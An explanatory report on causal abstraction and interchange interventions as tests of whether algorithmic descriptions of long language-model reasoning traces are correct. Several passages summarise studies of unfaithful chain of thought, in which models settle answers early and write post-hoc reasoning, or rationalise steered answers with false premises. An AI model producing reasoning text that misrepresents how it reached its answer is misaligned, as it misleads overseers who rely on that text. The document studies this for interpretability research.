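# Causal abstraction as a test of explanations of long language-model generations

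## What is a long generation, and what would it mean to explain it correctly?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Recent models write at length before they answer, and people who read that writing tend to describe it as an algorithm in which the model searches, hits a dead end and backtracks. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when such a description of a complicated system is correct. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the theory for neural networks, traces its origins to work on weather and brain data, where experiments are expensive or impossible. Experiments on a neural network are easy, since a researcher can stop the computation anywhere, change a number and let the rest run. Whether the theory also suits long generated text depends on how such text is produced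 and on what "correct" should mean for a description of it.

### The generation loop

The unit of text is the token, which may be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes in one pass a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

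The number $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens differ by one point in score, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely at $T=1$ and about 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, as *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) explains.

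A trace is the full text of one such run. A rollout is one sampled continuation of either a prompt or a trace cut off partway. Two rollouts from the same point can diverge at a single unlikely token and end in different answers.

Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training mostly leaves the working unsupervised and shapes it only through the reward for a good final answer. The working has become very long. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave nine frontier systems 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. Average output per problem ranged from 22,200 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. Problems this hard push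 the figures up, but length also varies a good deal at similar difficulty, and nobody can tell from the prompt how many steps a run will take. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 used 13,776 tokens on one problem it solved and 53,593 on a comparable one it got wrong.

### Two routes from earlier steps to later ones

Inside the network every token position has its own column of computation. The bottom of the column turns the token into a vector of numbers, and each layer above computes a new vector from the ones below. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the activation at position $i$ and layer $k$ as

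$$r_i^k = h^k(r_1^{k-1}, \dots, r_i^{k-1})$$

so layer $k$ draws on the layer below, at its own position and at all earlier ones, and never on later positions. The mechanism that fetches material from earlier positions is attention. The current position computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at each earlier position, and collects a mixture of those positions' value vectors, weighted by how well the keys match. Old keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache.

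An early step can affect a later one through the visible text, which is fed back into the network at the bottom layer, or through the cached activations, which attention at later positions reads directly.

The two routes, the cache and the sampled tokens, differ in how much serial computation they allow. Information in the cache moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so in a 60-layer network a result can pass through at most 60 layers on that route, however long the text is. Only a sampled token carries a result from a late layer back to the first layer, which is why Korbak and colleagues argue that any sufficiently long serial computation has to pass through the text.

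The text captures only part of the model's state, though. In an ordinary model, the output of the top layer is used only to compute the vocabulary scores, but the activations below it leave their keys and values in the cache, where later positions can still use them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on models that reason without words, describes how a state that holds several plausible next steps collapses into one written word. It treats the rest of the state as discarded, which is too strong a claim for an ordinary model.

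*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a network computes something at one position for the benefit of later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help later. The paper's experiments found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues built a small task that requires pre-caching. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats the token that most often followed the letter A in the first half. To solve the task, a network has to record at each early position whether the previous token was an A, which doesn't help it predict the next token because that token is random. When they blocked the training signal that runs from later positions back to earlier ones, the network failed to learn the task. This is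 a toy problem, but it shows that a network can store information that is useful only later.

In an undisturbed run, everything in the cache can be recomputed from the text and the network's weights. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, where they first collect traces and then obtain the activations at every position from a single pass over the finished text. If a researcher intervenes in the run, for instance by overwriting an activation while leaving every word in place, recomputing from the text no longer reproduces the cache.

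### A puzzle and a proposed explanation

This report uses a constructed example throughout, in which a model must make 26 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7, using each once, with addition, subtraction and multiplication. In its trace, the model first writes 5×7=35, then writes that 35 and 3 give only 38, 32 or 105. It goes back, writes 3×7=21 and finishes with 21+5=26.

Most readers would call this depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it ends, then returns to the most recent point that still has an untried move. The state of the search is the pool of numbers left and the list of untried moves. To make the proposal definite, we assume the search tries products first, starting with the largest, and once two numbers remain, tries their sum, difference and product in that order.

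| What the trace contains | Pool | Moves still untried from this pool |
|---|---|---|
| the puzzle | 3, 5, 7 | 5×7, 3×7, 3×5, then six sums and differences |
| 5×7=35 | 3, 35 | 35+3, 35−3, 35×3 |
| 38, 32 and 105 all miss | 3, 35 | none |
| the return | 3, 5, 7 | 3×7, 3×5, then six sums and differences |
| 3×7=21 | 5, 21 | 21+5, 21−5, 21×5 |
| 21+5=26 | 26 | search stops |

The text of the trace contains most of the pool but not the list of untried moves. If the network has such a list, it must store it in activations or recompute it from the text each time.

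### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the model "does depth-first search" on this puzzle may mean that the algorithm gives the same answers as the model. That claim is weak here because 3×7+5 is the only solution, apart from the order in which it is written, so every correct method gives the same answer, including looking the puzzle up in a memorised table.

A stronger claim is that the algorithm's steps match the text. Breadth-first search would give the right answer but the wrong sequence of steps, because it would work out all nine first moves before combining any result with the third number. Much work on traces is at this level. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted the segments of their open-weight models' traces into categories such as planning, exploration, backtracking and verification.

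The strongest claim is that the algorithm's steps match the causal process that produces the text. For this to be true, some tokens or activations must correspond to the pool and others to the list, and what the model writes next must depend on them as the search specifies.

Now suppose that the network finds 3×7+5 within its layers while it processes the prompt, before it writes the first word of the trace. It then writes the kind of text its training favoured, with a false start on 5×7, a backtrack, and the solution that was already in the cache. The answer and the text are the same as before, token for token. Depth-first search still gives the same answers and matches the words, but the strongest claim is false because the network didn't get 3×7 from a list of untried moves.

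The supposition is reasonable. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that today's frontier models, without written reasoning, solve half of the tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, which corresponds to roughly 1,500 reasoning tokens from the older model o3-mini. The puzzle has 27 lines of play and plausibly falls within that range.

There is also evidence that models sometimes reach an answer before they write the reasoning for it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It predicted the final answer at successive points in each trace in three ways: with a probe (a small classifier trained on activations), by cutting the trace short and prompting the model to answer immediately, and with a second language model that saw only the text. On multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall,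 the first two methods were accurate from the start, while the text-only model became accurate much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the text-only model improved was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. The same model may therefore settle on an answer early for some questions and work it out while writing for others.

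In their results on backtracking, written reversals appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which counts against the idea that dead ends are generally for show. It was much less clear whether a given reversal coincided with a shift. Backtracking from 35 and 3 in the puzzle is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty during the run, but weak evidence that the uncertainty was resolved at that line.

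In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five small models' answers from their activations before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 on three tasks, with one exception, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, a technique known as steering, often flipped the answer. The models then wrote reasons for the new answer, in one case using the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja and colleagues found much the same for the decision whether to call an external tool, with flip rates of up to 79%.

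Both teams added their vector throughout the generation, not only before it began, so these flips show only that the direction influences the outcome at some point. The decision could still have stayed open for most of the trace.

A probe may also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it will eventually answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) isolated this weakness in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using a synthetic task in which the model names several candidates before it chooses. Just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the name of a wrong candidate, their probe recovered that name 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, hardly above chance. The effect isn't universal, since with another model, task and type of probe, the eventual answer was easier to recover than the upcoming candidate. In the puzzle, detecting 3×7 one token before "3×7" appears is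 therefore not evidence of an early decision. The probe would have to detect it while the trace is still working through 35 and 3, and even then the model might not be using the information.

A deliberately constructed case shows the gap between text and cause more clearly. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model whose training prompts contained the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning towards it. The model was trained on the same reasoning texts as an ordinary baseline model. Having the answer doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, but nobody could tell from those texts whether it did. Sometimes the text does reveal the gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe traces that miscalculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later use the correct 13 without comment, so the written step didn't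 produce the 13.

### Why altered runs decide the matter

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with it. By that standard, the two weaker claims establish little. Agreement on answers covers only undisturbed runs, and a match with the text covers only words already generated, so neither implies anything about what would have happened if some intermediate quantity had been different.

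The strongest claim has a testable consequence, which a minimal example in Geiger's talk illustrates. An algorithm adds 1, 2 and 3 by first computing the inner sum 1+2=3. In a second run, on 4, 5 and 6, the inner sum is 9. If the 9 replaces the 3 in the first run, the algorithm returns 12 instead of 6. If an activation in a network carries the inner sum, then replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second must also make the network return 12.

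The same sort of test works on the puzzle, where a network that runs depth-first search and one that settled on 3×7+5 at the outset produce identical traces until we intervene. Suppose that right after 5×7=35, we change the leftover number from 3 to 9 wherever the network holds it. Depth-first search would then try 35+9=44, then 35−9=26, and stop without backtracking. The settled network doesn't use the leftover number, so its trace should still backtrack and reach 21+5=26, unless the network reacts to the oddity of the edit, which is a real complication with edits of this kind. We could instead remove 3×7 from the list of untried moves. Depth-first search would then try everything else and end without a solution, while the settled network would still write 21+5=26.

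A real run may well fall between these cases. A network could actually search through 35 and 3 and then have the whole of 3×7+5 ready before it writes the next 3, so that depth-first search describes only the first half of the trace. Even in the settled network, the text has some causal effect, because the digits in "35+3" lead the network to write "38" next. The dispute is over whether the pool and the list govern the choice of moves. Testing this requires first specifying which tokens or activations stand for the pool, which stand for the list, and which changes to them correspond to which changes in the search.

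## How does causal abstraction define a correct high-level description?

In causal abstraction, such a specification is called an alignment. Given an alignment, an algorithm correctly describes a network if matching interventions on the two always lead to matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this definition for neural networks, building on earlier theory about causal models in general. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) defined when two causal models count as consistent descriptions of the same system. Beckers and Halpern (2019) singled out the case where each variable in the simpler model summarises its own cluster of variables in the detailed one.

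### One task, two causal models

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. Input variables depend on nothing else. If no variable depends on itself, even through a chain of others, then the inputs and mechanisms together fix every value in the model. For a model $M$, Geiger and colleagues write this complete state as $\mathrm{Solve}(M)$. (Their theory also allows loops, which they illustrate with a sorting algorithm.)

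Their main worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, each of which may be a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has four input variables, two intermediate truth values and one output:

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

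Each bracket has the value True when the statement inside it holds.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants. For example, if the input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square and we fix $Y_1$ to False, it stays False even though the first two shapes match. $Y_2$ is also False because the last two shapes differ, so the two truth values agree and $Z$ becomes True. The input shapes keep their values because an intervention doesn't affect upstream variables. Supplying an input is itself a hard intervention on the input variables, so a theory of interventions also covers ordinary runs.

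A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and the arithmetic of the weights as mechanisms. The network in the example has eight input neurons, two per shape, and a fixed pair of numbers represents each kind of shape. Hidden layers of eight neurons follow, then two output neurons, one for True and one for False. The network's answer is the output with the larger value. Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand. In the first hidden layer, four neurons depend only on the first pair of shapes and the other four only on the second pair.

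### Intervene, then translate

An alignment sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftovers that don't correspond to any of the algorithm's variables. In the example, the first four neurons of the first hidden layer form the group for $Y_1$, and the other four form the group for $Y_2$. The later hidden neurons are leftovers. Every group except the leftovers has a value map, which translates the numbers in the group into a value of the algorithm's variable. For $Z$, the map gives True when the True neuron's value is larger than the False neuron's.

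Taken together, the value maps yield a translation $\tau$ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm. They also yield a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The second translation applies only to interventions that fix whole groups, since changing two of the four neurons for $Y_1$ corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. The algorithm $H$ is then a correct description of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

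$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it finish and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. The two results must match. Rubenstein and colleagues call this relation an exact transformation. When both translations come from an alignment of the kind just described, the relation is a constructive abstraction. An everyday example is assembly code, which leaves out how individual bits move in the hardware but is fully accurate about what it keeps.

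The equation has to hold for every translatable intervention, and this makes it much harder to satisfy than agreement on ordinary inputs. A second example from the same paper illustrates this, though not in the way the paper intends. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ by computing

$$y_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \qquad y_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \qquad y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

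and returning half of their sum. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. To illustrate, they drop $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$, and reduce the merged variable to a yes or no: is $x_1$ at least as large as $x_2$? The resulting algorithm returns $x_1$ if yes and $x_2$ if no.

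This algorithm fails the test, even though it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers and anybody could read its comparison off the network's hidden neurons. Suppose we run the network on 2 and 5, but give $y_1$ and $y_2$ the values they have on 4 and 3, which are 1 and 0. The network returns $(1+0+7)/2 = 4$, but the algorithm, with its comparison switched to yes, returns the first number, 2. They disagree because the network uses the size of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable doesn't record. Geiger and colleagues present the final step as an abstraction like the others, but it is one only if we restrict interventions to the inputs.

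Merging values does no harm when they all have the same downstream effects. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. Describing the cause of a peck as "crimson" would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. For this bird, an algorithm can use the single value "red" for both shades without losing anything.

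### Swapping values between runs

A group of four neurons has infinitely many possible settings, and most of them never occur. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which test settings the network produces on another input. They run the model on a source input, record the values of some chosen variables, and then run the model on a base input with those variables fixed to the recorded values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating "activation patching" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", although other researchers also use the term for deleting activations or adding vectors to them.

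Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The algorithm predicts the following:

| Run | First pair matches ($Y_1$) | Second pair matches ($Y_2$) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | True | False | False |
| source | False | True | False |
| base, with $Y_2$ from the source | True | True | True |
| base, with $Y_1$ from the source | False | False | True |
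| base, with both from the source | False | True | False |

To swap $Y_2$, Geiger and colleagues copy the values of the last four neurons of the first hidden layer from the source run into the base run. The network's answer changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicts. Neither input produces True by itself, so the network can't have produced this answer by simply repeating its computation on one of them.

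With only two possible answers, a single success is weak evidence, so the test has to cover many combinations. Three kinds of shape in four places make $3^4 = 81$ inputs. For interventions on $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ alone, any input can be the base and any can be the source, which gives $(3^4)^2 = 6{,}561$ pairings. To fix both variables, the test takes $Y_1$ from one source and $Y_2$ from another, for $(3^4)^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations. The algorithm's output depends only on $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so these last tests also check that the shapes in the base don't affect the network's output once both variables are fixed. Code that accompanies the paper confirms that the hand-built network passes every test.

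The same procedure supplies the value maps for the intermediate variables. A researcher chooses the groups of neurons and specifies which input numbers represent which shapes. For each input, the map then pairs the setting of the four neurons assigned to $Y_1$ with the value the algorithm gives $Y_1$. There are nine possible first pairs of shapes, so the map covers at most nine settings of those neurons. Settings from the three matching pairs map to True, and settings from the other six map to False. If two inputs produced the same setting but different values of $Y_1$, no consistent map would exist, and the description would fail under that alignment before the researcher made any swaps.

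Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report the share they pass. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{output in } \tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{output in } \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

Here $P$ is a probability distribution over interchange interventions, and the term in brackets is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on undisturbed inputs. A network can score 100% on that agreement and much lower on IIA. The method's developers note in a Stanford AI Lab blog post that standard behavioural testing would not reveal the difference.

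### When one neuron serves several variables

The hand-built network keeps its two truth values in separate neurons, but a trained network doesn't have to, because a single neuron can help represent several things at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make a correct description look wrong.

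Their example is a tiny network that computes "and". It treats its two inputs, each 1 for True or 0 for False, as a point in the plane and rotates that point by 20 degrees to get two hidden values. It answers True if these values add up to more than 1.8. The sums for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, and only two True inputs give 1.88, so the network always answers correctly. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and returns True if both are True.

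Suppose the first hidden neuron stands for the first input. The base is (False, True) and the source is (True, True). When we give the first variable its source value, both of the algorithm's inputs are True and it returns True. In the network, the first neuron gets 0.60 from the source while the second keeps 0.94 from the base. Their sum, 1.54, is below the threshold, so the network outputs False.

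The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating the two hidden values back by 20 degrees puts each original input on its own axis. We can then replace the first coordinate, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. The hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True. With this rotation, every interchange intervention matches the algorithm.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation for larger networks. A researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each variable of the algorithm. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. DAS then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent (repeated small changes that reduce the error) to bring the network's answers as close as possible to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Before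 DAS, researchers had to guess which groups of neurons to test or try them one after another, and the Stanford AI Lab post describes the number of possible alignments as astronomically large.

After a swap in rotated coordinates, each neuron's value mixes contributions from the source and the base. Because the value still depends on the base input, the swap isn't a hard intervention on the neurons. Geiger and colleagues widened the theory in the 2025 paper to cover such cases, allowing any change that turns old mechanisms into new ones. They then identified the families of changes that behave like hard interventions: changes to different variables can be made in either order, and a second change to the same variable overrides the first. Swaps along separate axes of a rotated space satisfy both conditions. A rotation is also reversible, so the new coordinates describe the same network without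 losing information.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. With 16 neurons per layer, the two-variable algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer the learned alignment scored 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer, so the two truth values could be swapped separately early in the network but not near the output. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same data used to fit the rotation, so they are on the high side.

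The team also tested a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. Like the two-variable algorithm, it gives the right answer on every input, so ordinary testing could not distinguish the two. The interventions did distinguish them, since the rival algorithm's IIA stayed close to 50% in every layer.

A perfect score can still be misleading about what a network has computed. In a second experiment, the team used a version of BERT, an older language model, that had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. A further rotation within that part isolated the identity of the word from the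 first sentence, with an IIA of about 97%. The network apparently stored the two words there, so replacing them also replaced the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA at chance level, which suggests that this network does store whether the first pair matches and not the objects themselves.

DAS also had some success on untrained networks with random weights, which had learned no algorithm for it to find. It could not raise IIA above chance when these networks were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer has so many directions that some of them will happen to produce the desired changes. This was an early sign of the objection that too many algorithms can pass the test.

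### What a score depends on

IIA is one way of grading a description that doesn't fit perfectly. The general form, which Geiger and colleagues call an approximate transformation, has the same two sides as the exact equation but measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The researcher has to choose a measure $\mathrm{Sim}$ of how similar two states are, a distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average, that combines many comparisons into one number.

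An addition example in the paper shows how much depends on these choices. The detailed model adds any two whole numbers. The simplified model first rounds both down to multiples of ten and then adds. If the detailed model's sum is also rounded down, the two agree unless the final digits add up to ten or more, in which case the simplified sum is ten too low. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, so the average error is 4.5, as the paper reports.

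The result for the same two models changes with how we measure error and which inputs we test. If we count exact agreement instead of measuring distance, the simplified model is right 55% of the time. If we take the worst case, as Beckers and colleagues did in their 2019 work on approximate abstraction, the error is 10. If we test only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the error is zero.

For IIA, the similarity measure is agreement on the output and the statistic is the average, which leaves the distribution open. In the shapes task, suppose we draw bases and sources at random and test a neuron that has no effect on anything as a candidate for $Y_1$. Swapping its value never changes the network's answer. The algorithm's answer doesn't change either, as long as $Y_1$ has the same value in both runs. A random pair of shapes matches one time in three, so this happens with probability

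$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

and the useless neuron scores about 56%. If we choose only sources whose $Y_1$ differs from the base, it scores zero. An IIA of 60% may therefore be close to worthless or fairly informative, depending on how the experimenters drew their pairs.

IIA also measures only the output. The exact equation compares complete states, so a network that gave the right final answer after a swap but had the wrong intermediate values would violate the equation without losing any IIA. Other common measures compare the probabilities that the network and the algorithm give to each answer, which picks up changes too small to alter the answer. In their preprint, Geiger and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the situation, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some inputs and a much less faithful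 one for others. Two studies that report the same IIA therefore haven't necessarily found equally good descriptions.

### States that no input produces

The value maps for intermediate variables cover only states that some input produces. If we set the four neurons for $Y_1$ to values that no input produces, the map doesn't assign them a value of $Y_1$, so the equation implies nothing about what the network should do next. This keeps meaningless edits out of the test, but it also limits which questions we can use the test to answer.

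One edit to the number puzzle changes the leftover from 3 to 9 after 5×7=35. If some group of activations stands for the leftover, we have to copy those activations from a run in which 9 really was left over. We can't insert a vector that we merely believe to mean 9. A run on the numbers 9, 10 and 11 would work, because the search would start with 10×11=110 and leave 9.

Removing 3×7 from the list of untried moves is harder. The original run contains a list without 3×7 only after the model has written 3×7=21, so the source would come later in the text than the place where we want to insert it. The shapes network doesn't have this problem because each of its variables has one fixed location.

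A value that occurs naturally in one run may also form an unnatural combination when it is transplanted into another. The hand-built network avoids this because each half of its first hidden layer depends on only one pair of inputs. When Geiger and colleagues swap $Y_2$, the layer ends up exactly as it would be on the ordinary input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle. After a swap in a reasoning trace, the model's state may not match any ordinary input. In the puzzle, a leftover of 9 would coexist with a prompt and several lines of text that still contain a 3, and the model may never have been in such a state.

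The choice of inputs can affect the verdict even when every state is natural. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. According to the post, a description that names the other input as the cause still counts as a valid abstraction and fails only when the inputs differ. One reply accepts the example but proposes that such a description should explicitly require the inputs to be equal. This condition seems to make the predictions correct, although the description would still name the wrong cause. The number puzzle could have the same problem. If every test puzzle lists its numbers from smallest to largest, the number left over after the largest product is also the first number in the prompt. A network that always selects the first number would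 then be hard to distinguish from one that tracks which number is unused.

### Where probability drops out

Geiger and colleagues say they leave probability out of the theory because they focus on deterministic neural networks. A single pass through a network is deterministic, since the same text and intervention always produce the same next-token scores. $\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)$ is then a single state, and comparing it once with the algorithm settles whether the two agree on that intervention.

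The generation loop adds a random draw after every pass. After the same swap in the puzzle, the model might write 35+9 in one rollout and 35×9 in another, so the left side of the equation no longer has one definite value. If the network's text differs from the algorithm's prediction, the cause may be a wrong description or the random draw. Causal abstraction doesn't have to be limited to deterministic models, and Beckers and Halpern's version was for probabilistic causal models from the start. An experimenter can also make the loop deterministic by always taking the highest-scoring token. The result then applies only to the one trace that the model writes under that rule, and people normally run these models with sampling.

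## Can the definition cover an algorithm that loops until it is done?

The algorithm in the shapes example has seven variables for every input, but the number of variables in a depth-first search depends on how long it runs. On 3, 5 and 7 the search succeeds with its second product, but it would go through all 27 lines of play if it couldn't reach the target. We can't list the variables of a run without knowing when it will end. The network has the same problem, because its sampling loop adds a column of activations for every token.

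In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) point out that theories of causal models nearly always assume a fixed, finite set of variables. They allow infinitely many. In their example, a radar screen shows blips from an unknown number of aircraft, and the variable for the 77th aircraft's position has the value "undefined" if there is no 77th. Each variable has a place in time and may depend on any number of earlier variables but no later ones. We can therefore compute the values in order, and an intervention still has exactly one result. Generated text fits this scheme well, since each token depends on all the earlier ones.

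Ibeling and Icard also prove that these systems of equations are equivalent to a class of programs that write each variable once and never erase it, much as a language model only appends to its text. The extra freedom means that, in a rich enough program, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether one variable ever influences another, because the answer depends on all possible interventions.

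### A sorting algorithm with room for any number of passes

Geiger and colleagues write a loop as a causal model with infinitely many variables. Their example is bubble sort, which puts a list of numbers in order. Each pass compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third numbers of the resulting list, and so on to the end. The algorithm repeats these passes until no more swaps are needed.

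The causal model is a grid with infinitely many rows, one for each pass, and infinitely many columns, one for each position in the list. The variable $X_i^j$ holds the number at position $i$ when pass $j$ begins. $Z_i^j$ records whether the left number in a comparison is larger, and $Y_i^j$ holds the larger number, which goes into the next comparison. Variables that a run doesn't use have a blank value, written $\bot$, so for a list of three numbers, every column after the third is blank.

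| Pass | List before | First comparison | Second comparison | List after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 and 2: swap | 3 and 1: swap | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 and 1: swap | 2 and 3: keep | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2: keep | 2 and 3: keep | 1, 2, 3 |

(The table follows the paper's verbal description. Some of the printed formulas contradict it and would not turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3.)

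The output is the list that appears in two successive rows. The model never stops, and all later rows repeat the sorted list.

We can intervene on any part of this grid. If we change the first number after pass one from 2 to 5, pass two starts from 5, 1, 3 and the final list is 1, 3, 5. If we force the first comparison to come out wrong, pass one produces 3, 1, 2, and pass two still sorts the list.

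### What each simplification loses

Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in stages. They begin by dropping the comparisons and the carried numbers, so that each row follows directly from the one above it. For a list $x_1, \dots, x_k$, a pass produces

$$x'_i = \min\big(\max(x_1,\dots,x_i),\ x_{i+1}\big) \ \text{ for } i<k, \qquad x'_k = \max(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

This model still has separate passes and still predicts 1, 3, 5 after the change from 2 to 5. Nothing in it now corresponds to the forced comparison, so the model is just as correct for any system that gets from one row to the next some other way.

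The next stage merges all the later values in a column into one variable, which holds the history of that position. For the input 3, 2, 1, the histories are (2, 1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 2, 2, …) and (3, 3, 3, 3, …). The value in each of the first two positions after pass two depends on the other position's value after pass one, so their histories depend on each other. The simplified model therefore contains cycles, although the detailed one has none. It also can't represent a change to a single pass, such as our change of the 2 to 5, because that value is now one entry in a group and an alignment translates only interventions that fix whole groups of variables.

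The last stage keeps only the value at which each history settles, here 1, 2 and 3. The mechanisms now turn an unsorted list into a sorted one, and they would be the same for selection sort, which repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number. After all the stages, we can still say that the algorithm sorts, but merging the passes removes the detail needed to say that it bubble-sorts.

Even "it sorts" is correct only for a narrow set of interventions. Suppose we fix the entire history of the first position to either 5, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 1, 1, 1, …. Both histories settle at 1, so they are the same intervention in the last model. But in the detailed model, the first leads to 1, 3, 5 and the second to 1, 1, 3. The paper's definitions exclude this case because an intervention can fix only finitely many variables, and each history contains infinitely many. The remaining interventions are on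 the input list, and agreement on those means only that the models give the same answers.

Descriptions of physical systems at equilibrium have a similar limit. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), the paper in which Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations, gives conditions under which a model of the equilibrium correctly summarises a process in time. For example, suppose two quantities update together by the rules $a' = b/2 + 1$ and $b' = a/2$. They settle at $a = 4/3$ and $b = 2/3$, the solution of the cyclic equations $a = b/2+1$ and $b = a/2$. If we hold $a$ at 4 forever, $b$ settles at 2, as the cyclic equations predict. But if we set $a$ to 4 only once, both quantities return to equilibrium, and the equilibrium model can at best represent this as no intervention.

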